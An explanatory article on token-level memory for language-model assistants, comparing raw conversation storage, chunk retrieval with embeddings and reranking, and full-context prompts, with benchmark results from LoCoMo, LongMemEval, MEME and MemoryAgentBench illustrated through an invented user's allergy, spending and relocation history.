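# Token-level memory for language models: raw text, summaries, knowledge graphs and databases

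## What token-level memory is and how a language model uses it

Token-level memory is text or structured records that a program keeps outside a language model and adds to the model's prompt when a question needs them. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and the model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat assistants rely on token-level memory to use what a user told them months earlier. The saved items can be the user's own words, summaries, short factual sentences, a network of linked people and things, or database records. A collection of saved items is called a store.

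### Why a long conversation needs a store

A language model can draw an answer only from its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every user. Once the model has answered, it keeps nothing from the exchange, a property researchers call statelessness. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and uses tools. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links statelessness to a familiar fault of agents, which repeat their own reasoning errors because nothing carries over from one task to the next.

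A chat looks continuous because the application sends the earlier messages again with each new one. Putting the whole conversation into the prompt, with no search, is called full context. The conversation must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and accuracy can fall well before it reaches that limit. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, questions about a user's past chats. GPT-4o answered 87.0% correctly with only the relevant sessions in the prompt, but 60.6% with the full history of about 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Newer models may lose less.

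A larger context window would not fully replace memory. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to read more tokens from memory proper, which requires deciding what to save, when to update it, how to settle contradictions and what to delete.

### Token-level, parametric and latent memory

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) defines token-level memory as memory in textual form, including raw conversation, summaries, databases and knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities linked by relations. The paper contrasts this with latent-space memory, which stores information as numbers in a compressed internal format. Latent-space memory typically consists of hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute from the tokens, but the paper also includes information trained into the weights.

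*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides that second family, which gives three kinds of memory: token-level, parametric (in the weights) and latent (in hidden states). *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Latent memory leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while parametric memory writes into the parameters of a memory module. Han and colleagues, however, classify hidden states as parametric memory.

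Wang and colleagues name two main advantages of storing memory as text. A developer can replace the language model and keep the store, and a person can read what the store holds. They also name drawbacks. Text takes more room than the information in it requires, and it can be hard to tell which of two contradictory saved statements is correct. Triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, may not suit a complicated conversation.

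Latent memory packs information more tightly, and developers can train it together with the model. Wang and colleagues add that it resembles human memory, though that resemblance alone doesn't make it more accurate. Their system, M+, builds on MemoryLLM, which keeps a pool of vectors (lists of numbers) in every layer of the model and discards some at random whenever new text comes in. MemoryLLM's recall weakens beyond about 20,000 tokens. M+ moves the discarded vectors into a second pool of up to 150,000 and fetches 2,560 of them per layer when the model writes, which extended retention to more than 160,000 tokens. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on eight A100 graphics processors, and the first of three training stages alone took four weeks. Switching to another model would mean training again, whereas a text store only needs to be copied.

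Memory can also be kept in a model's weights, with no outside store. Li, Tian and Zhou (2026), in *Data Management for Agentic Memory*, note that this makes access fast, because there is no search, but makes the memory harder to query, edit or delete precisely. Han and colleagues write that outside stores give the strongest support for permissions, deletion logs and provenance (the link from a derived item to the words it came from). This is a strong reason for an assistant to keep a user's medical history as text.

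### A test conversation

A short invented conversation makes it possible to see what each form of memory keeps and loses. Mara talks to an assistant on four days:

- On 3 March she says that she may be allergic to peanuts.
- On 10 March she pays €40 for an allergy test. The result is negative for peanuts and positive for cashews.
- On 2 April she moves from Leeds to Porto but keeps the Leeds flat until June.
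- On 9 May she pays €25 for a second appointment and tells the assistant: "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others".

These remarks are short enough to fit into any prompt, but in a real history they would be scattered among hundreds of messages about recipes, trains and work. Five questions to the assistant after 9 May each require something different from the store.

| Question | Correct answer | What the store must preserve |
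|---|---|---|
| What exactly did Mara say about suggesting cashews? | "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others" | The wording, with its exception |
| How much has she spent in total? | €65 | Two amounts from sessions two months apart |
| Where does she live now? | Porto | The order of events, and the difference between living somewhere and keeping a flat there |
| Is she allergic to peanuts? | No, the test was negative | The result, and its priority over the earlier suspicion |
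| Why was she tested? | She suspected a peanut allergy | The suspicion, although the test has refuted it |

Making one of the last two questions easier to answer can make the other harder. If a system deletes the suspicion of 3 March once the test result arrives, it can more easily answer that Mara has no peanut allergy, but it loses the reason for the test.

### Writing, indexing, retrieving and answering

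*Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in six parts, ⟨K, V, Q, I, R, A⟩. The scheme builds on that of Wu and colleagues, who treat memory as a long list of key-value pairs, (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂) and so on. Below, "the reader" means the language model that answers from the retrieved items.

| Part | Meaning | One possible choice for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| K, keys | What the search compares with the question | "Mara tested negative for peanuts and positive for cashews" |
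| V, values | What the reader receives | The session of 10 March, word for word |
| Q, query | The request that goes to the search | "Is Mara allergic to peanuts?" |
| I, index | The arrangement of the keys | A flat list with dates |
| R, retrieval | The procedure that picks keys and follows them to their values | The three closest keys, then their sessions |
| A, answering | The way the reader turns the values into a reply | A prompt with the sessions and the question |

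The work has four stages: extraction, indexing, retrieval and answering. In extraction, a model goes through the new conversation and produces keys and values. Keys can be summaries, factual statements, keywords, tags, entities, triples or the raw session itself, among other forms. In indexing, the system may add the new keys as entries, use them to revise old entries, delete old entries, or discard the new keys as unnecessary. On 2 April, it has to either add an entry for Porto next to the one for Leeds or overwrite the Leeds entry. Hu and colleagues cite recent work against outright deletion, since a user may refer back to an old fact such as a former job. Extraction and indexing can wait until a session ends, while retrieval and answering may run after every message from the user.

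A key and its value are often the same text. In A-Mem, as Hu and colleagues analyse it, the reader receives the keys themselves. Other systems search one form and pass another to the reader. If the sentence about Mara's test result is both key and value, the reader can tell that peanuts are safe but doesn't receive the €40 price. Using the original session as the value keeps the price available, and the search is just as easy because the key is unchanged.

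A form of memory can therefore work well as an index for finding evidence but badly as the evidence itself. Wu and colleagues observed this with extracted facts, which are short standalone sentences that a model draws from the conversation. Accuracy mostly fell when the facts replaced the original text, except on questions that span several sessions, but rose when the facts served as additional keys to that text. Many disputes over the best form of memory depend on whether it is used as the index or the evidence, and even Hu and colleagues' results for graphs reverse depending on the value that the reader receives. Raw values are complete but take more storage and more computation to read than derived values, which are shorter and may lose information.

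A model can rewrite the user's question before searching. If someone asks what Mara spent in March, the model can turn "in March" into a start date and an end date so that the search skips everything outside that range. On questions about time, Wu and colleagues found that this improved the share of evidence retrieved by 11.3% on average when the values were rounds (one user message and the assistant's reply) and by 6.8% when they were whole sessions. The gain depended on using a strong model to work out the dates. Llama 3.1 8B often invented a range or missed a reference to time.

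Models can also make mistakes at the answering stage. Wu and colleagues tested this stage separately by giving the reader exactly the sessions that contained the evidence. GPT-4o still scored up to 10 percentage points lower with a poor presentation of those sessions than with the best one. The best presentation combined a structured data format for the items with Chain-of-Note, in which the reader first copies out the relevant information from each item and then reasons from those notes. For Mara's total, the reader would write down two notes, €40 and €25, and add them.

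### Embeddings, cosine similarity and reranking

Most systems find the right keys with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it places texts of similar meaning close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which may not have meanings a person could name. A simplified example could use just three numbers, measuring how much a text is about food and allergies, money, and housing, in that order. The question "Is Mara allergic to peanuts?" might become q = (3, 1, 0).

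The usual measure of closeness between the question q and an item d is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the session of 3 March has the embedding (4, 1, 0), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 13. The denominator is √10 × √17, or about 13.04, so the similarity is about 0.997.

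| Session | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, possible peanut allergy | (4, 1, 0) | 0.997 | 0.60 |
| 9 May, €25 and the cashew instruction | (4, 3, 0) | 0.949 | 0.10 |
| 10 March, €40 and the test result | (3, 3, 0) | 0.894 | 0.95 |
| 2 April, move to Porto | (0, 1, 4) | 0.077 | not scored |

The session of 3 March ranks first because its wording is close to the question's, although it contains only a suspicion. The test result ranks third, behind a session about cashews. If the system gave the reader only the top two sessions, the reader would not have the test result and would probably answer that Mara may be allergic.

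A reranker can correct the order. It is a model that takes the question together with one retrieved item and scores how well the item answers the question. The scores give a new ranking. In the example, the system fetches three sessions, the reranker scores them as in the last column, and the reader receives the two best, 10 March and 3 March, which together contain the result and the suspicion. The first search is fast because the system can compute the embeddings of stored items in advance, but a reranker has to run again for every pair of question and item, so it suits a short list. Several keys may also lead to the same value, which Hu and colleagues give as another reason to fetch more keys than the reader needs. A second ranking then has to decide among the values.

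Li and colleagues describe systems that search with both embeddings and BM25, an older method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, and then rerank the combined results. Wu and colleagues found that BM25 alone did clearly worse than two embedding models in most of the settings they tried.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Much of the published evidence on conversational memory comes from two benchmarks, or standard tests. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They had pairs of language-model agents chat with each other, giving each agent its own persona and a timeline of causally linked life events. Human annotators then corrected the conversations for consistency. The conversations include shared pictures and resemble messages between two friends more than a session with an assistant.

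Descriptions of LoCoMo give different sizes. The published version of *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* gives an average of 600 turns and 16,000 tokens per conversation, while its project page gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. A project collaborator, adymaharana, explained on the code-hosting site GitHub that the team had cut an earlier release of 50 conversations down to the longest ones. Ten remain, with an average of 27.2 sessions each, according to *AMA* (2026).

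The ten conversations come with 1,986 questions, but most comparisons use only 1,540 of them. *AMA* counts 841 single-hop questions, which need one piece of evidence, 282 multi-hop questions, which combine several, 321 questions about time, and 96 that also need general knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial questions, which a system should decline to answer. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) excludes them because they are not part of the standard setting, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026) notes a practical obstacle to using them, which is that 444 have no reference answer. The usual LoCoMo score therefore shows little or nothing about whether a system declines questions it cannot answer.

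LongMemEval, from Wu and colleagues, simulates a user talking to an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own history. A history is about 115,000 tokens long in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, and about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions in the larger one, LongMemEval-M. The team generated questions with language models and kept about 5% of them after heavy editing. They then simulated chats in which the user reveals the relevant fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. People edited roughly 70% of these sessions. The team scattered these sessions among unrelated chats, half simulated and half from public collections.

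The questions test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, following updates, reasoning about time, and abstaining when the history holds no answer. Three of the seven question types concern a single session and ask for something the user said, something the assistant said, or a reply that fits the user's preferences. The other four types are multi-session questions, knowledge-update questions, temporal questions, and 30 questions with a false premise. A question about Mara's total of €65 would be multi-session, and one about her move to Porto would be a knowledge update.

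Both benchmarks also mark where the evidence is. According to *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (2026), LoCoMo labels the conversation turns, and LongMemEval labels the sessions and the positions within them. Researchers can therefore measure the search separately from the answer, usually with recall at k, the share of the marked evidence that appears among the first k retrieved items. Recall at k measures how well the keys work, while the accuracy of the answers also depends on the values and the reader.

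LoCoMo originally scored replies with F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply, recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Adding correct detail to a reply can therefore lower its score, as *Synthius-Mem* (2026) shows with a question about pets. The reference answer is "Two cats and a dog", and the system replied "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey". All five reference words occur in the thirteen-word reply, so recall is 1, but precision is 5/13 and F1 is only 0.56.

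Later work mostly uses a language model as a judge, which is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply right or wrong. *Mem0* (2025), a paper on a widely used memory system, reports a 26% relative gain over OpenAI's memory by this measure. *Synthius-Mem* notes that Mem0's judge is instructed to be generous and that another team uses a five-point scale. These differences are one reason not to compare scores across papers.

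LongMemEval specifies its judge more precisely. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o with separate instructions for several question types. The judge accepts a count of days that is off by one. On knowledge updates, it accepts a reply that mentions the old state as long as the new one is there, so "Mara used to live in Leeds and now lives in Porto" would pass. It also accepts any reply equivalent to the reference, so the benchmark does not measure the verbatim recall that Mara's cashew instruction needs. The judge's verdicts matched those of human experts on more than 97% of replies overall, and on 90% in its weakest categories.

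Later audits found LoCoMo harder to judge. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked every label the judge had given and agreed with 97.4% of them for LongMemEval and 92.2% for LoCoMo. In *EvalMem* (2026), agreement was 96.7% on a sample of 120 answers from three benchmarks. Changing the judge moved LoCoMo scores by at most 0.6 points and did not alter the ranking of seven systems, so rankings may be more reliable than individual labels.

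Some of the reference answers are wrong. The experts who worked on *LazyMem* found errors in 19 of the 314 LoCoMo questions they audited, or about 6%, close to the 6.4% that *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites for all of LoCoMo. A lead of a point or two on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence for one form of memory over another. The latter paper also objects that both benchmarks mix memory with reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a reader that had the evidence but failed to draw the right inference. The paper is arguing for its own benchmark, but the objection also applies to Mara's questions, because a reader can be given both payments and still add them up wrongly.

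Newer tests use far longer histories. BEAM extends conversations to 10 million tokens, according to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026). The same paper lists HaluMem, a benchmark that checks how well systems extract and update memories as well as their final answers. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) contains 451 questions about the recorded work of web agents instead of conversations, with histories of 25 million and 115 million tokens.

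## Keeping the raw conversation

The simplest form of memory keeps the words of the conversation unchanged. Developers use the name "raw memory" for three different arrangements:

- full context, with the entire history in every prompt
- truncation, in which the application sends only the most recent turns and drops the rest
- a chunk store, in which it cuts the history into chunks (stretches of the original text, kept word for word), holds them outside the prompt and fetches a few for each question.

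In all three arrangements, the reader receives Mara's own words, so no other model could have distorted them. The arrangements differ in how much of her text the reader receives and how many resources that takes.

### The whole history in the prompt

Most chats now fit into a prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million tokens for that model and the cheaper Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card lists up to 1 million. A LongMemEval-S history fits easily in any of these windows, but a LongMemEval-M history is too long for all of them.

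Price is a tighter limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model costs $8 per million input tokens, so one question over the 115,000 tokens of a LongMemEval-S history costs about $0.92 before the model writes anything. Caching can reduce this sharply, because the provider keeps the processed form of a prompt's unchanged beginning and charges less to reuse it. At Anthropic's rate of $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads, the same history costs about $0.02, which is less than sending 4,000 tokens of newly selected chunks at the normal price.

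The saving lasts only as long as the cache. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic offers cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input. Someone who asks an assistant one question every morning would therefore pay the full price each time. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. In AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* price list, input costs $10 per million tokens in the 272,000-token tier and $20 in the 1.05-million-token tier.

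The model also has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word, so a longer history means a longer wait unless it is already cached. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

Whether accuracy still falls as the prompt grows depends on the task. In OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, a model has to find one of several similar passages in a very long text. The programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million. GraphWalks is harder because the model has to follow links through a large network described in the prompt. The website Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that Claude Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 F1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at 1 million, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.9 to 68.1.

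Conversations show a similar pattern at much shorter lengths. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, used MEME, a benchmark of 100 invented histories in which facts change over time and some facts depend on others. Each history includes about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant talk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, recalled single facts almost as well from the full history (97%) as from the relevant sessions alone (99%). On cascade questions, which require using a stated rule to work out how a change in one fact affects another, it scored 48% with the full history and 82% with the relevant sessions. Irrelevant text seems to do little harm to the model's ability to find a fact, but much more to its ability to work out the consequences of a change.

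### Only the most recent turns

Truncation takes little compute and needs no search, but it can discard text that a later question requires. If the prompt has room for only Mara's last two sessions, the reader can quote the cashew instruction and say that she lives in Porto. But those sessions contain no evidence about peanuts or the reason for the test, and the reader would calculate her total spending as €25.

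Some applications keep the beginning of the history as well as the end. Bao and colleagues did this in their full-context runs when a history exceeded their 128,000-token limit, cutting the middle and leaving a marker in its place. With room for two sessions, the same rule would keep those of 3 March and 9 May. The reader would see Mara's suspicion about peanuts without the test that refuted it.

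Coding agents have usually summarised older work instead of dropping it, a step called compaction. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to keep and retrieve context when the window fills.

### Cutting, labelling and searching the chunks

A chunk store keeps everything, but chunk size affects whether a search finds the right passages. A very large chunk covers many subjects, so one mention of a payment barely affects its embedding. A very small chunk can lose its context. If Mara had written only "it came back negative", a chunk containing just that sentence would not mention peanuts.

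Bao and colleagues built a deliberately plain chunk store called RAW-RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for fetching text and adding it to a prompt. The system works in six steps:

1. It writes out each message with its date, speaker and text, using captions in place of images.
2. It cuts the history into windows of 256 tokens, each of which repeats the last 32 tokens of the one before.
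3. It computes an embedding for every window.
4. When a question arrives, it picks the 128 windows with the highest cosine similarity to the question.
5. A reranker scores each of these against the question and keeps the best 15.
6. The reader receives the selected text and answers.

In symbols, with H for the history, e for the embedding model and r for the reranker, the candidates D and the final evidence S for a question q are

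D = Top₁₂₈ { cos(e(q), e(c)) : c ∈ chunks(H) }

S = Top₁₅ { r(q, c) : c ∈ D }

No language model rewrites any of the text. The overlap ensures that any sentence of up to 32 tokens appears whole in at least one window. The dates let the reader put Leeds and Porto in order, and the speaker labels let it separate what Mara said from what the assistant suggested. On LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MEME, RAW-RAG searches the short windows but gives the reader the full text of every turn that appears, even partly, in a selected window. On LongMemEval, supplying full turns and adding labels raised the average length of the evidence from about 3,800 tokens to 11,400.

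A new window starts every 224 tokens, so a history of T tokens produces about (T − 32) / 224 windows. A LongMemEval-S history produces roughly 514, and the first search, which keeps up to 128, discards three quarters of them. An average LoCoMo conversation of 16,000 tokens produces only about 72, not counting the text added by dates and names. LoCoMo is a fairly easy test of retrieval because the first search may discard nothing, and the 15 final windows contain about a fifth of the conversation.

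Bao and colleagues tested different settings on MemoryAgentBench, with GPT-4o mini as the reader. The benchmark has 2,071 questions from 14 sources, including chats, novels, labelled examples and lists of conflicting facts. The default configuration scored 48.32%.

| Change to RAW-RAG | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 44.40 | −3.92 |
| 1 chunk kept | 36.59 | −11.73 |
| 5 chunks kept | 47.10 | −1.21 |
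| 60 chunks kept | 47.91 | −0.41 |
| 120 chunks kept | 33.74 | −14.57 |
| 128-token chunks | 48.08 | −0.24 |
| 1,024-token chunks | 48.04 | −0.28 |

The exact chunk size hardly mattered, and neither did the number of chunks, as long as it was between 5 and 60. Giving the reader 120 chunks was worse than giving it one.

Fixed windows ignore changes of subject. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the raw text by topic instead. Its system, Threader, uses a small language model to read the current segment and the next turn, and decide whether the turn continues the segment or starts a new one. Threader stores three embeddings for each segment: one for the user's words, one for the assistant's and one for both together. Assistants write at length, so a single embedding could mostly reflect the reply and miss a short remark such as Mara's €25. The search combines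 these embeddings with BM25 and a reranker.

On LongMemEval, Threader beat the best of seven rivals by 3.33% with GPT-5 nano as the reader and by 6.84% with GPT-5 mini. The comparison supports raw text but provides little evidence on whether topic segments are better than fixed windows, because none of the seven was a plain store of fixed windows with a reranker. Threader's small model had also learned topic boundaries partly from the session breaks in LongMemEval.

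### Mara's questions in a chunk store

Suppose that Mara's remarks lie among a year of messages about other things, and that RAW-RAG searches them.

| Question | What the search must find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did she say about suggesting cashews? | One passage that shares the question's wording | Correct, with the exception intact |
| How much has she spent in total? | Every payment | Too low if the search misses one |
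| Where does she live now? | The move to Porto, with its date | Correct, unless older messages about Leeds fill all 15 places |
| Is she allergic to peanuts? | The test result | Correct, because 15 places leave room for both the suspicion and the result |
| Why was she tested? | The suspicion of 3 March | Probably correct, although that passage doesn't mention a test |

This method is weakest at totals, because the search has to find every payment. If it has a 95% chance of finding each payment, independently of the others, it finds both of Mara's payments about 90% of the time (0.95²). With twenty payments, it finds all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If those twenty payments were in separate turns, far apart, the search could not return them all, because it is limited to 15 chunks. The reader would add up whatever it received, with no sign that anything was missing.

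MEME includes questions about a single stable fact and aggregation questions, which ask for several values from different places. With RAW-RAG, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 97% of the single-fact questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered all of them, but they scored only 19% and 21% on aggregation. Search was only part of the cause, since the same models scored just 47% and 63% on aggregation when Bao and colleagues gave them all the relevant sessions.

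### RAW-RAG against other memory systems

Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with twelve memory systems that process the conversation more heavily, using seven combinations of benchmark and reader. RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of them. Its closest rivals were EverMemOS, which divides a history into episodes and extracts facts from them; Memora, which stores facts and linked episodes under short labels; and MemMachine, which keeps the original messages and adds extracted facts. The table's last column shows whether Bao and colleagues ran the rival system themselves.

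| Benchmark and reader | RAW-RAG | Best other memory system | Full context | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | 72.30 | New run |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1 mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | 80.60 | Earlier paper |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1 mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | 65.60 | Earlier paper |
| MEME, GPT-4o mini | 39.30 | MemMachine, 37.06 | 29.31 | New run |
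| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | MemMachine, 44.71 | 63.17 | New run |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | no result | New run |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | no result | New run |

Bao and colleagues tested every system with the same procedure on MEME and MemoryAgentBench. On LoCoMo, they ran SimpleMem, MemMachine and, with GPT-4o mini only, Memora themselves. They took most of the other LoCoMo and LongMemEval scores from earlier papers and tried to match RAW-RAG's settings to those papers. Copied scores can be unreliable. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, published LoCoMo scores for Mem0 range from 58.64 to 66.88, and Bao and colleagues found that the highest doesn't match the average of Mem0's own category scores.

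RAW-RAG's lead on LongMemEval is less than one question in 500, and its leads on LoCoMo are under a point, so these three results are effectively ties. Its leads on MemoryAgentBench are larger, at 4.5 and 5.5 points, and come from new runs under common conditions. Even the ties are notable because RAW-RAG's storage and search are so simple. Its reader prompt is more elaborate. On LoCoMo and LongMemEval, it has seven steps, which include listing the relevant memories, converting relative dates and checking for contradictions. With a prompt for the shortest possible answer, the LoCoMo score with GPT-4o mini fell from 89.07 to 85.78.

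Earlier papers had reported much weaker results for retrieval over raw text. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 of these evaluations and found that several had used very large chunks or retrieved very few. Mem0's paper never gave the reader model more than two chunks. Nemori's paper used chunks of 4,096 tokens and reported 30.20% on LoCoMo for raw-text retrieval. Bao and colleagues did not rerun these baselines with one setting changed at a time, so it is unknown how much each setting affected the results.

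On MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG scored 1.5 points below MemMachine and 19.98 points below full context. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o mini did better with RAW-RAG than with full context, so the better choice depends on the reader. None of the readers in these comparisons was among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger reader may well do better with full context whenever the history fits.

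The other exception is PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about which reply suits a particular user. RAW-RAG scored 49.62% and came third of seven, behind EverMemOS at 53.25% and MemOS, which extracts facts and preferences, at 50.72%. Both maintain a profile of the user. RAW-RAG may have done less well here because it searches by similarity, and a request to translate an email may not resemble the old messages that show how the user likes to sound. On the original PersonaMem, however, Cai and colleagues got the best score with Threader, which also keeps raw text.

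### Adding facts, summaries or links

Bao and colleagues then added three common kinds of processing to RAW-RAG, one at a time, and each lowered its score on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | What changes | Score | Difference in points | Time to build and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | | 48.32 | | 12 minutes |
| Summaries | The system searches each window together with a summary of it, and the reader receives both | 42.51 | −5.81 | 2.9 hours |
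| Links | The search also considers windows that a model has linked to the best matches | 42.54 | −5.78 | 4.3 hours |
| Facts | Up to six short facts replace each window, in the search and in the prompt | 28.70 | −19.62 | 8.8 hours |

(The times cover the 11 sources that do not test conflicting facts.)

Facts may have scored much lower partly because fifteen facts contain far less text than fifteen windows, which gave the reader less evidence. Extraction can also separate an example from its label, and in some of the sources the model must classify a new sentence from labelled examples. Scores on the part of the benchmark that includes these sources fell from 47.68% to 15.37%. The result is weak evidence about facts used only as an index, because the reader never received the original windows.

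Most of the loss from summaries and links came from one part of the benchmark, in which numbered facts contradict each other and the fact with the highest number is the newest. Scores on that part fell from 46% to about 27%, while scores on the other three parts changed by less than 2.5 points each. The version with links also started from 32 windows instead of 128 before adding their neighbours, so the links may not have caused its loss.

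### Building time and search time

A chunk store is quick to build because it doesn't use a language model to process the text. Over ten MEME histories and 110 questions, RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to ingest the text and 256 seconds to search it. The next-fastest system, EMem, which breaks a conversation into short self-contained statements, took 1,562 seconds in total for both steps, and EverMemOS took 9,301. On a single conversation of 1,710 messages and nearly a million tokens, ingestion took 0.33 hours with RAW-RAG, 3.25 hours with MemOS and 26.95 hours with Memora.

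RAW-RAG is slower to search, at about 2.3 seconds per question compared with about 1.1 for Mem0, because its reranker has to score 128 windows each time. But Mem0 took so much longer to build its store that its total time would match RAW-RAG's only after about 3,200 questions on the same ten histories.

Systems that rewrite a conversation also use compute to have a model read text. For a 100,000-token history, Cai and colleagues found that the models building the memory read 2 times that amount in total for Mem0, 9 times for MemU, 13 times for EverMemOS and 21 times for A-Mem. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) add in *MemSifter* that most stored memories are never needed again, so much of this work is wasted.

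### Evidence found and evidence used

Bao and colleagues measured the search and the reader separately. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained enough evidence. Utilization is the accuracy on those questions alone. If Cᵢ is 1 when the evidence for question i is sufficient and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is the score of the answer, and N is the number of questions, then

coverage = Σ Cᵢ / N

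utilization = Σ CᵢYᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

On MemoryAgentBench, a language model judged whether each system had enough evidence to answer each question. RAW-RAG had enough for 45.29% of the questions, the highest coverage of the seven systems. Mem0 followed at 40.03%, and MemU was last at 19.07%. Utilization, which measures how well the reader used the evidence, varied much less, from 80% to 90%, and RAW-RAG was in the middle at 84.43%. EMem had the highest utilization, at 89.71%, but its coverage was only 34.72%.

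RAW-RAG also had the highest coverage on MEME, 76.35% against 70.37% for MemMachine. MemMachine still gave more correct answers from sufficient evidence (691 against 669, out of 1,188 questions) because its reader used the evidence better.

A retrieved passage can contain the right value without showing why it is right. A mention of Porto is of little use if nothing shows that Porto came after Leeds. For MEME questions about sequences and dependent facts, Bao and colleagues checked whether the retrieved text also included the order of events or the rule that led to the value. In cases where each system found the value, RAW-RAG also found this supporting information 62% of the time, compared with 57% for MemMachine and 10% for MemU, which stores short summaries.

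Bao and colleagues also tested whether better search could improve results from the other stores. They used the reference answers to select the most useful items from everything each system had saved. GPT-4o mini then scored 57.54% on MEME from RAW-RAG's store, 57.46% from MemMachine's, 48.36% from EMem's and 32.26% from Mem0's. It scored 61.60% when given the relevant original sessions. The two stores that kept the original messages came closest to that score, which suggests that the other systems lost information when saving the conversations. How much they lost is uncertain, because the way items were selected and packed also affected the scores, and memories that Mem0 had overwritten were no longer available.

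### Objections to raw storage

Raw text is repetitive. People restate things, greet the assistant and change their minds, and overlapping windows duplicate some of the text. Storing it takes little disk space, about 4 megabytes per million tokens of English. Prompt space matters more, but chunks can be kept small. On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG gave its reader 3,916 tokens on average, compared with 15,395 for EverMemOS and 26,297 for MemMachine. On LongMemEval, removing the expansion to complete turns cut the evidence to 4,144 tokens, and the score rose from 87.53% to 89.20%. Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete transcript includes everything the user mentioned in passing.

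Another complaint is noise. Tan and colleagues write that a flat store of raw segments leads to low retrieval accuracy and poor use of what is retrieved. Their system, MemSifter, leaves the store as it is and improves the search. A small model reads the raw sessions, reasons about the current task and lists the ten most relevant sessions. If the history is too long for the small model, embeddings narrow it down first. The main model receives only the selected sessions. Tan and colleagues trained the small model by measuring how much its choices improved the main model's results over having no memory, with more credit for useful sessions near the top of the list. MemSifter matched or exceeded earlier systems on eight benchmarks. Noise therefore looks more like a problem of selection than of raw text itself, and RAW-RAG's reranker is a simpler way to address it.

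A raw store also doesn't record the current state. It contains both Leeds and Porto, and both the suspicion and the test, so the reader has to work out the current state for every question. A capable reader often can, and Mem0 even scored slightly higher on LoCoMo when Bao and colleagues disabled its updates and deletions. Weaker readers struggle even with the right evidence. Given all the relevant sessions in order, GPT-4o mini correctly answered under 2% of the cascade questions in MEME, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82%. When RAW-RAG chose the evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3.66%, so a strong reader is not enough when the search misses a step. Other software may also need the current state directly. A delivery service, for example, needs one address for Mara and can't be expected to interpret her old messages.

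The hardest objection to answer is that a search for the best 15 chunks can miss relevant ones. Fetching many more can make the reader model's answers worse, as happened with 120 chunks. Putting the whole history in the prompt works better if it fits and the reader model is strong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 59% on MEME's aggregation questions with full context, against 21% with RAW-RAG. EMem, which uses short statements, scored 36%. If the history is too long for the prompt, a plain chunk store cannot guarantee that Mara's total includes every payment.

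## Summaries

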